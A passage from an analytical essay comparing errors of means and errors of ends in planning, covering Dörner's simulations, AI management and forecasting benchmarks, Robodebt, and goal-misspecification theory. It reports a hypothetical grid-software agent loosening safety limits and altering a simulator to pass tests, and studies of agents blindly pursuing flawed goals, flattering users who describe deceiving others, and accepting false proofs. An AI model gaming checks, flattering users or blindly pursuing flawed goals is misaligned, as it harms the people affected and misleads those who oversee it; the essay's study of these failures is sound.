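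Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every known society has oppressed people because of race, sex, religion or birth, fought unnecessary wars, or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams argues that we are in much the same position, since we can see how far our values have improved but not how far they still have to go. He expects moral progress to finish gradually, so the first people with no serious errors would have been raised by people with very few. But his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

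The weak point is the claim that our position resembles theirs. Free speech and universal suffrage may let adult citizens who are wronged complain in a way that Roman slaves could not, but they do little for animals, future people or foreigners, who can't vote in the country that affects them. Williams also admits that he is not a historian and that his view of how often wrongdoers were sincere is largely an impression.

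His second argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that a society could be wrong about many things, including who has moral standing, how to punish crime, what it owes the world's poor, and how much to do for future generations. On some questions, such as abortion, it could be wrong in either direction. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, Americans have tolerated about a million killings a year. If they don't, and our culture has wrongly taught women that they must continue accidental pregnancies, it has disrupted about as many lives. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is comparable to killing a million people.

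If we are 95% confident that each of 15 practices is not catastrophic, and the 15 questions are independent, the chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. The chance that at least one is catastrophic is then about 54%.

That result depends on the starting confidence and on how the questions are related. Williams expects some of the possible catastrophes to be mutually exclusive, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently, and this raises the total. But if all 15 practices rested on the same moral theory, they could instead all be right or all be wrong.

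| Chance that each of 15 practices is catastrophic | If no two can both be catastrophic | If they are independent | If all stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 54% | 5% |
| 1% | 15% | 14% | 1% |

Williams thinks that 15 practices is far too few and that some of the probabilities are well above 5%. If 100 independent practices each have even a 1% chance of being catastrophic, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. But the number of practices is partly a matter of choice, because we can divide one worry into several. The argument is better as a warning against being completely confident despite many small doubts than as a measurement of how often societies pursue bad ends.

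The main reply is that there may be nothing for a whole society to be wrong about. Moral relativists and non-realists deny that any objective morality exists beyond what people and societies value. A commenter on a LessWrong forum post, also titled *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, accepts that people a century from now may look back at 2025 and find catastrophes. But he thinks they will be judging from their own point of view, and that no single point of view is the true one.

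Williams rejects relativism and writes for readers who share his moral realism. He finds it incredible that a sincere Nazi could have lived well by the only morality that applied to him. But whether or not objective moral truths exist, a society can fail by its own considered values or damage the interests of the people it affects. The relativist's reply is stronger where people disagree about whose interests count, as they do with fetuses and pigs, which are among Williams's largest examples.

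Another reply is that morality excuses innocent mistakes. Williams answers that sincerity might reduce the punishment people deserve without making what they did acceptable. This point matters less for classifying errors, because the competence test concerns the source of the harm, not blame.

Even if Williams is right, not all his catastrophes are errors of ends, because he deliberately treats moral and factual mistakes alike. In one of his examples, one antisemite wants to kill Jews because he believes genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and another because he believes all Jews belong to a conspiracy against civilisation. The first man's error is one of ends, since correcting it would require different values. If the second man's end was to protect civilisation, his error was one of means, since accurate information would have removed his reason for killing. Most of the possible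 mistakes Williams lists concern values at least in part, but some depend on facts that research could establish, such as whether a religious upbringing damages children.

### By number and by severity

Errors of means are probably much more common than errors of ends among recorded failures, if we judge by the broad goals the planners were meant to serve. Collections of these failures are full of bad forecasts, abandoned decisions and poorly executed laws, and better information or management could have prevented many of them. A manager who already has good reason to trust her goal can use these collections to decide what to check first.

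The share of each kind of error among all harmful plans is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of the harmful plans that achieved their aims. Researchers could estimate it by drawing a random sample of laws from a year such as 1925, ignoring their reputations, and applying the competence test to each. Andrews comes closest to this by looking at ordinary projects instead of famous disasters, but his evaluators judged the projects as they ended. With old laws, historians would have had time to discover harm that officials at the time considered a success. They would still have to argue about the standard of judgement, and they would still miss whatever their own generation gets wrong.

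Measured by severity, the answer depends on very few cases. The Great Leap famine killed more people than all the other failures examined so far combined, and most of those deaths came from errors of means. On that evidence alone, errors of means have also done more harm. But Williams sets the threshold for his examples at roughly a million serious victims a year, so within 45 years a single unrecognised catastrophe of that size would have as many victims as the highest estimate of the famine's deaths, 45 million. The comparison excludes some of history's worst acts, such as those of slave traders and conquerors who simply wanted other people's labour or land, because they don't meet the definition of a well-intentioned plan.

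## What AI forecasting and planning could repair

If most recorded failures are errors of means, an AI system that forecasts and plans better than officials could prevent many of them. The number depends on how badly people do without help, how much better AI does, and whether anyone acts on its advice.

### How people run a simulated town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied how people think when they have to govern something complicated. Dörner (1983) explained in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture in Berlin, that politicians dislike being observed. But many newspaper readers believe they could govern better, so he built computer simulations and let people try.

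In one simulation, twelve people each received dictatorial powers over Tanaland, an invented region of Africa, and had to improve its inhabitants' lives. Most began by improving medical care and the food supply. The population then grew faster than the harvests, and people starved.

Dörner's best-known simulation was Lohhausen, a small town modeled with more than 2,000 variables. In *Complex Problem Solving*, Dörner and Funke (2017) describe how students acted as mayor for ten simulated years, which took ten hours of real time. There were 48 students, according to a blog post titled *Dietrich Dorner* (2008). Many ruined the town, leaving it with high unemployment and failing businesses, while others made it prosper.

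Dörner compared the most and least successful participants.

| Task | Successful participants | Unsuccessful participants |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the goal | Worked out exactly what they wanted and kept to clear priorities | Attended to the most obvious problem until another caught their eye |
| Gathering information | Came to ask fewer but more detailed questions, and often repeated the answers in their own words | Asked more questions, in less detail |
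| Planning | Stayed with a subject and came back to it | Jumped between subjects or got lost in one detail |
| Deciding | Made more decisions and supported each aim with several measures | Made fewer decisions, with little connection between them |
| Reviewing their own methods | Did so more often | Did so less often |

A mayor who wants a "more pleasant" town hasn't necessarily chosen a wrong end, but the goal gives him little to plan for. Dörner thought that people who stated their goals as comparatives, such as "better" or "more pleasant", never knew exactly what they wanted.

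Unsuccessful participants in his simulations also became aggressive or tried to escape the task. Some turned a village into a forced labour camp surrounded by barbed wire. Others responded to a simulated famine by saying that people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. These were only simulations, so we can't tell what the participants would have done in office. Still, their behaviour suggests that planners who fail at a decent goal may start pursuing a worse one. If so, better planning would also prevent some errors of ends.

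The experiments have serious weaknesses. In *Microworlds Based on Linear Equation Systems*, Funke (1993) objected that researchers had no good way to define a mayor's success. Adding up jobs, energy use and money in the bank, for example, would give an arbitrary score. The samples were often small, few researchers repeated the studies, and nobody controlled for what participants already knew. Participants also had to govern while still learning how the town worked, so a single experiment of their own could damage it beyond repair. In *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, Funke (2001) added that the simulations differed so much that their results were very hard to compare.

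Newer research has also revised one of Dörner's findings. Early studies found that intelligence tests did not predict success, but Strohhecker reports in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* that later studies with more advanced tests found a moderate relationship.

The general finding that people manage such systems badly holds without Lohhausen. Strohhecker reviews several other simulations. In one, a simple rule for managing a new product beat 87% of the participants. In another, 74% of those managing a fishery bought too many boats. In the beer game, where players manage the stages of a supply chain, teams' costs averaged ten times the benchmark. These are errors of means, since the participants had clear goals but mishandled delays and side effects.

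### Language models as managers

Researchers have recently given similar tasks to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had sixteen models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers. It set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large customers. It had to infer how satisfied customers were from sales, cancellations and complaints. Spending often took weeks to bring in revenue, and competitors and customers' tastes kept changing.

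Each model had three attempts. The table shows a selection.

| Manager | Attempts that ended in bankruptcy | Final cash in the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.4 million |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 |
| Simple rule | Not reported | $15.8 million |

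Of the 48 attempts, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and only the top three models ever finished with more money than they started with. The simple rule, which beat them all, kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. But the comparison is unfair to the models, because the researchers tried many versions of the rule in the simulation and reported the best, while each model had to learn the business as it went. The comparison therefore shows that a manager could have done better with simple methods, but not that an untested rule would have beaten the models.

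The better models behaved in some ways like Dörner's better mayors. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three weak models and wrote more contingency plans. They also took a wider range of actions than Claude Opus 4.7, which soon settled into cutting costs and waiting.

Even the best models were unreliable, though. GPT-5.6 Sol made over $10 million in one attempt and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. A government gets only one attempt, so it should care more about how often an adviser fails than about its best result. Stronger models have come out since, and the results include no human managers, so we can't say whether AI would do better than Dörner's students.

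Results from other simulations are mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), eleven models managed a company's finances, and the company survived all 132 simulated months in only 16% of attempts. By contrast, every model in *FM-Bench* (2026) kept an organisation running to the end against competitors, while simple scripted managers failed in seven of nine attempts. Whether a model beats a fixed rule evidently depends heavily on the simulation and the rule.

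Skill in business also may not transfer to government. *CoffeeBench* (2026) had eight models take turns running a coffee roaster that traded with five other simulated firms for 90 days. The best model bought its inputs far more cheaply than the others, and the leading models sold at higher prices. These prices help the roaster, but a government responsible for farmers, roasters and customers gains little when one of them gets a better price at another's expense.

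Some simulations are closer to public policy. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a model set taxes for a simulated population and came close to the rates recommended in economic theory, although the simulation relied on strong assumptions. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes Emergence World, in which AI agents governed themselves for weeks. Some of these societies remained stable and others collapsed, depending only on which model ran the agents.

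*Business Arena* (2026) points out that realistic simulations have no single right answer to score against, while simpler ones leave out much of what makes the work hard, a difficulty Funke would recognise. A high score can therefore mean either that a model manages well or that the simulation was easy.

Evidence from real work suggests that faster execution doesn't automatically bring better outcomes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Tasks other than coding, such as deciding what to build and testing it, probably limit what reaches users. The gap between output and benefit resembles that in the World Bank projects that delivered roads and training but no lasting improvement.

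### Forecasting real events

AI has made clearer progress at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench collects probability forecasts from models and people for events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have read the answers. It grades them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

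In October 2025 the institute reported a score of about 0.08 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.10 for the best model (lower is better). It projected that models would catch up around late 2026. According to a September 2026 report, an AI system had won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. Luck plays a large part in who comes first in a single tournament, but the win fits the trend.

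Most tournament questions, however, are about whether something will happen, while officials need to know what difference a policy would make. Nobody can fully check a forecast of that difference, because we see what happens either with the policy or without it, never both. Many of the harms in this report also took years to appear, and tournament questions usually cover the coming weeks or months.

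Randomised experiments avoid the first difficulty because they compare people who received a treatment with people who didn't. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, where 1 is a perfect linear match. It also did well on studies that were unpublished when it was trained, so it wasn't just remembering the answers. But most survey experiments measure how people respond to a short text. GPT-4's predictions were much less accurate for large studies that compared many ways of changing attitudes or behaviour, which are closer to what governments do.

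*GPS-Bench* (2026) tests models on legislation, scoring both whether a bill passes and what happens afterward. It also cites a review of 35 studies that simulated societies with language models, 15 of which judged their results only by whether they looked plausible. A simulated population that behaves plausibly could mislead officials more than an obviously crude one, because they would have less reason to doubt it.

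### Shulman's case for AI advisers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, made an ambitious case for AI advice in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He argued that advisers much more capable than today's, if leaders trusted them, could have prevented most of the harm from COVID-19. He went through the pandemic from beginning to end:

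1. **Preparation.** Experts already knew that coronaviruses were dangerous. Since COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion of damage, Shulman thinks it would have been worth spending up to $100 billion a year on prevention. AI advisers could have made this case to governments, which could then have built a global network to detect new diseases.
2. **The first cases.** Local officials in Wuhan may have kept bad news from their superiors to protect their careers. AI could have helped the central government see what was happening, and given local officials an excuse to report it, because they would only have been following the advice.
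3. **Containment.** Advisers could have told governments which flights to stop and whether their contact tracing was good enough.
4. **Testing.** The American public health agency, the CDC, delayed testing by botching its own test while preventing others from using theirs. An adviser could have shown the president what the delay would cost him.
5. **Vaccines.** Governments could have spent ten times as much on producing vaccines early. They could also have run challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI could have found the rules and people that were slowing the process down.
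6. **Public opinion.** Advisers that conservatives trusted could have told them that refusing vaccines was killing conservative voters.

The spending figure in the first step is plausible. If a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. But a government should spend that much only if the money would remove the whole risk.

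Most of these failures count as errors of means under the competence test, because governments wanted to stop the pandemic and went about it badly. However, besides supplying forecasts, Shulman's advisers would protect officials from blame and get around obstructive agencies. The local official in the second step may already know that the disease is dangerous, so a better forecast won't help unless it also changes what happens to him when he reports the disease.

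The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested several objections, including that nobody can know some of these things without running experiments, however intelligent they are. Shulman replied that some people already forecast political and social events better than others, so progress must be possible. This difference in skill shows that forecasting can improve, but not by how much.

Another objection is that people won't trust the AI. Shulman thinks persuading leaders may be enough. Leaders could have their own allies build or audit an adviser, and they have a strong interest in policies that work. If everyone knew what an honest AI had recommended, politicians would look worse for ignoring its advice and could blame it for unpopular decisions.

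Wiblin also pointed out that politics is about power, so an opposition party could ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman answered that most people would find this appalling, and that the tactic works only when voters blame the wrong side. He argued that if even 5% of voters used AI to work out who was responsible, they could decide elections. This is the least certain part of his case, because the AI would have to be trustworthy and enough voters would have to want to know.

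Shulman worries that people will use AI to lock in their values. He doubts that many would buy a service that openly lied to them, but they might ask an AI to help them keep their faith or their politics. Governments could also use AI to make officials more loyal. He notes that the Soviet Union collapsed after Mikhail Gorbachev, who thought the system was terrible in many ways, became its leader. A regime that used AI to score and increase loyalty might never promote such a person. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's understanding of the world.

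### Challenger and the Sigma war games

Shulman's argument depends on leaders acting on good forecasts. Unheeded warnings are a hard test of that assumption, because someone had already made the right forecast.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold weather would make the boosters' rubber O-rings too stiff to seal the joints. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

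The engineers were right, but they didn't present their case well. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, some of which had launched in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage, which made the pattern obvious. O-rings were damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated from pre-launch data that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F (−1°C), and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F (16°C).

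An AI system could have done this analysis overnight, and a 13% chance of losing the crew would have been much harder to dismiss than a general worry about the cold. But the managers also had reasons not to listen. Thiokol's engineers had been warning their own company about the O-rings since the previous summer, and during the final discussion a senior Thiokol manager told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The AI's estimate could have saved the crew if it would have persuaded the managers to cancel the launch, but not if they cared too little about the crew's safety to cancel at a 13% risk.

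Better analysis would probably have made less difference in Vietnam, because people close to the decision already had a warning. In September 1964 the Pentagon held a war game, Sigma II-64, to explore what would happen if the United States bombed North Vietnam. In the game, bombing didn't make the North give up, and the American side ended up committing ground troops. A game that April had also gone badly for the United States. The September participants included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. The United States still began sustained bombing in March 1965 and had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam by 1968.

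A war game is weak evidence because its outcome depends partly on the people who write the scenario and play the enemy. LeMay disputed the result, and an official in 1964 could reasonably have doubted it too. An AI system might have run the game thousands of times with different assumptions and shown how often bombing failed. But if Daniel Ellsberg was right that presidents already had good warnings and feared the alternatives more, they needed an acceptable way out more than another forecast. An AI planner might have found one, though the president would still have had to accept the political damage of withdrawing.

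### Forecasts that governments require

One way to make officials use a forecast is to require it, as with reference class forecasting for the cost of large projects. A planner finds similar past projects, looks at how far they exceeded their budgets, and raises her own estimate accordingly. The adjustment is the same whether the original estimate was too low because of optimism or dishonesty.

Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. According to its guidance, a railway planner had to add 40% to her estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. One of the first projects to use the method was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base estimate of £255 million. Adding 57% raised this to about £400 million, while the promoters' own allowance for problems had raised it to only about £320 million.

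It's less clear whether the requirement has reduced cost overruns. Edinburgh eventually spent £776 million on its tram line, but it had shortened the route, so the final cost isn't a clean test of the forecast. The requirement hasn't ended large overruns. London's Crossrail railway opened in 2022, more than three years late and billions of pounds over budget.

A fall in the average overrun would be hard to interpret. Suppose planners estimate that a railway will cost £100 million, and it costs £140 million. If the government requires them to add 40% to their estimate, the overrun disappears, but the railway still costs £140 million. The public benefits only if the higher estimate leads the government to reject bad projects or choose cheaper ones. The public could even lose money if contractors see a larger budget and spend all of it.

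AI could improve forecasts by collecting data on thousands of past projects, including those that promoters prefer not to mention. But someone still has to decide which projects count as similar. Even if a promoter can't change how the forecast is calculated, he can argue that his railway is unlike the ones that went over budget.

### Whether officials take the advice

Officials who aren't required to use a forecast don't seem to give it much more weight when it comes from a computer than when it comes from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people relied more on a prediction from an algorithm than on the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually cautious, because the last experiment followed a scandal in which the authorities had wrongly accused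 thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly on an algorithm's advice. Officials may also respond differently to a modern AI system that can explain its predictions and answer questions. But if they treat AI like a human expert, they may ignore its warnings, as officials ignored those of Thiokol's engineers.

Strong evidence doesn't guarantee action either. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) studied 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their letters and messages. The cities adopted the changes in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence did little to predict adoption, and the best predictor was whether the trial had altered a letter the city already sent. These were cheap, uncontroversial improvements that the cities had chosen to test, so officials would probably be even less willing to abandon a major policy because of a forecast.

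*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, found that AI simulations could become useful when designers fitted them to how an institution already worked. It also warns that national security strategy and long-term climate policy often lack the stable, observable facts that would let officials check a simulation and learn to trust it. This is unfortunate because mistakes in planning wars are among the most harmful.

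Getting officials to act on warnings can therefore matter more than making the AI more accurate. Suppose AI detects 80% of the errors in an agency's plans, and officials act on 27% of its warnings. Together they prevent about 22% of the errors. Perfect detection would raise this only to 27%, while doubling the share of warnings that officials act on, with detection still at 80%, would raise it to 43%.

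## What AI assistance does when the goal is wrong

When a planner delegates part of a plan, the means she chose become someone else's end. An AI system told to stamp out the dialect would be in the same position as the town's teachers, but it would probably be more consistent and could work in every classroom at once. The council's mistake about causes would become the system's error of ends, and the better the system did its work, the more damage it would do.

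### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that this can happen without advanced AI. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings. It knew what each person had reported every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department divided each person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight, the department asked them to prove that their report was correct, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

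Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then loses her job. From January to June she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and truthfully reports no income. The Australian tax year starts in July, so her income for the year is A$26,000, and the program assigns A$1,000 of it to every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (I've simplified the rules), the program calculates that she was entitled to nothing. It bills her for 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

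Such cases were common because many people on benefits don't have steady work. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article whose author wrote an expert report on averaging. The legal magazine LSJ reports that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Staff had previously handled about 20,000 cases a year.

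*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. It later cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging and repaid what it had collected. Repayment couldn't undo all the harm; the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, heard an account of a young man's suicide.

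If the government's end in Robodebt was to recover genuine overpayments, averaging income was an error of means, because checking payslips would have served that end better. The program was built to do the arithmetic, not to check whether the debts were genuine, so a faster computer would only have produced false debts sooner. Robodebt was also a budget measure, so some officials may have cared more about the money than about whether people owed it, which would be an error of ends.

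The planners had plenty of warnings. In 2014 lawyers at another department, Social Services, advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging. The scheme continued until the government's own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it broke the law.

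Not everyone involved was well-intentioned. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated. Ministers who didn't know about the averaging could sincerely have expected the scheme to collect real debts.

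### How an incomplete goal does harm

The averaging rule was false, but a goal can also do harm by being incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. A machine receives a goal that includes only some of these features, and it keeps increasing those for as long as it can.

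Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents limited attention and screen space. The system's goal includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which is harder. It leaves out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. I chose the starting scores in this table and assumed that no score can fall below zero.

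| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the system's goal | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first, because raising revenue and engagement from a low level reduces diversity and well-being only slightly. After the midpoint, each further increase harms her more than it helps. She ends up worse off than when she started, although the system's score has risen the whole time. Anyone who watched only that score, or stopped checking halfway, would think the system was a success.

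Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal has fallen to its minimum. In my example the minimum is zero, so the loss is small. They also prove that the loss has no limit if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one missing feature can fall low enough. This holds whichever features the goal includes, as long as one is missing.

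The model describes the Aral Sea fairly well if its full list of features is taken to be the interests of the people affected. The rivers held a limited amount of water, the planners' goal included cotton but not fish, and the commercial catch fell to zero. Under the earlier formula for dividing loss between the two kinds of error, all of this loss comes from the error of ends.

### Catastrophe through competence

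*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much a designer would have to tell a very capable machine to make it safe. The machine's objective is fixed in advance and scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The machine knows its environment and picks the plan that scores highest.

One definition of catastrophe compares two machines. The first acts at random and does little harm, because causing serious damage takes skill. The second is extremely capable but has an objective unrelated to what people want, so it rearranges the world and destroys almost everything they value. An outcome is catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen threshold between these two results.

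One of their examples is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it will probably never produce a change that its human colleagues accept. But suppose it is highly capable and its objective rewards fewer outages and passing scores on simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent can reduce outages by loosening the limits. It can pass the tests by altering the simulator. The grid then looks more reliable until it has a catastrophic blackout.

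Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here v is the safety threshold, and q is the average value that a capable machine with an unrelated objective would achieve, plus half a standard deviation. A capable machine has some chance of being able to bring about each possible outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of those chances. If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bracket comes to about 2.3, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes and an amount anyone could supply.

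The requirement grows as either p or q shrinks, but much faster with p. If p were one in a trillion, the designer would need nearly 300 gigabytes, and a small enough p would make the requirement impossible to meet. Marklund and colleagues think a coding agent's designer would face an impossible requirement. Describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and she would need perhaps millions or billions of outcomes in case most of them proved unattainable. But the size of the bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to pick one out. Nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are or how small p is, so we can't tell from the theorem how likely this possible danger is.

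The proof also assumes that the machine can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups remain independent. Human preferences are more regular than that, so someone who learns that a blackout was terrible for one city's hospitals can guess that a blackout would be terrible for another's.

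They also prove that even a crude objective can do some good if the designer limits how far the machine optimises it, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. This matches the middle row of the table, where the recommender has optimised somewhat but not too much.

### What changes when people can revise the goal

Both results assume that nobody changes the goal after the machine starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a version in which the person checks the world at regular intervals and can give the machine a new goal or switch it off. In the recommender example, the designer could stop at the midpoint, or add diversity and well-being to the goal when they started to run low. She is then sure to gain, at least until the features matter equally to her, if three conditions hold:

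- At each check, the goal contains the features that matter most to her at that moment.
- The machine sacrifices other features only when this helps its goal.
- The machine changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks.

Without the second condition, the machine might destroy something valuable for a trivial gain before she could react, so the only plan that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately. The third condition is hard to meet with AI because speed is one of the main reasons for using it.

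Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover a machine that keeps learning what people want. They suggest that designers could watch such a machine act and correct it, and that the machine could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. Asking can take very little effort. If the officials running Robodebt had asked for payslips before assuming that anyone had lied, they would have found many of the program's mistakes.

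In both models, the person who revises the goal is also the one whose preferences define success, so she notices when things go wrong for her and can change the goal. The people who could have changed Robodebt did not receive its debt letters. Being able to revise a goal protects other people only if the planners find out about the harm and care about it.

### Is it enough for AI to do what its operator wants?

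Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018) that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Researchers call this intent alignment. An intent-aligned AI can still make mistakes, including about what the operator wants. In an earlier essay, *Corrigibility*, Christiano wrote that he wanted AI systems to help him make better decisions and clarify his preferences.

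An intent-aligned assistant would do more than follow instructions. If a minister wanted to collect only genuine debts, it would try to warn her that averaging produces false debts. But if the official who kept any mention of averaging out of the proposal had used such an assistant, it would have tried to help him write a misleading text.

Critics argue that intent alignment is not enough, because it aligns AI with the people who use it and not with the people it affects. If an operator's goal is harmful, a more powerful assistant achieves it more fully and leaves others less chance to resist. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence. For example, a recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wish may damage social cohesion. Some critics conclude that nobody should build very powerful AI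 until we know much more about which goals are right.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) also warns that an obedient AI may be more dangerous than a rebellious one. But several of its examples don't count against intent alignment. In one, an AI asked to end poverty eliminates the poor, which follows the words of the request but ignores what the person wanted. The critics' argument is stronger when operators mean exactly what they ask for, as the officials who sterilised people in institutions did.

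An AI could instead refuse to pursue bad ends, but then someone has to decide which ends are bad. If its developers decide and are wrong, their error affects everyone who uses the system. Medieval bishops or the eugenicists of 1920 would have built very different moral assistants from ours, and been as confident in them as we are in ours.

Defenders of intent alignment reply that knowing more about consequences corrects many goals as well as methods. A council that foresaw the grandparents' loneliness might never try to end the dialect. Carl Shulman's hope that honest AI advisers would improve people's understanding of the world rests partly on this idea. The historical cases only partly support it. Mao called off the killing of sparrows after reading a scientific report, but Soviet planners kept irrigating after their own commission predicted what would happen to the Aral Sea. I think the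 reply is right about planners who don't know they are harming people they care about, but someone needs to stop planners who know about the harm and go ahead anyway.

### Whether assistants question a flawed goal

A better-informed assistant helps a well-meaning planner only if the assistant speaks up. Shayegani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness*, using AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. They wrote 90 tasks in which a sensible assistant would hesitate. In some, the instruction was harmless in itself, but the content of a file made it harmful to carry out. Others were ambiguous, impossible or self-contradictory, such as a request to improve a computer's security by disabling its firewall rules.

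Across nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the agents pursued the goal blindly in 80.8% of cases on average. Prompts telling them to be careful lowered the rate, but it remained substantial. The agents often focused on how to do a task instead of whether to do it, and some justified an action simply by saying that the user had asked for it. Every task contained a problem by design, so agents will do much better on ordinary work.

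Chatbots also tend to approve of what people tell them they have done. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, which gives developers a commercial reason not to fix the problem. A related study, *ELEPHANT*, presented models with each side of a moral conflict separately and found that in 48% of cases they told both sides they weren't in the wrong.

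Mathematics gives a cleaner test because the flaw in the goal is certain. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition problems to ask for proofs of false statements. GPT-5, the best model they tested, still accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

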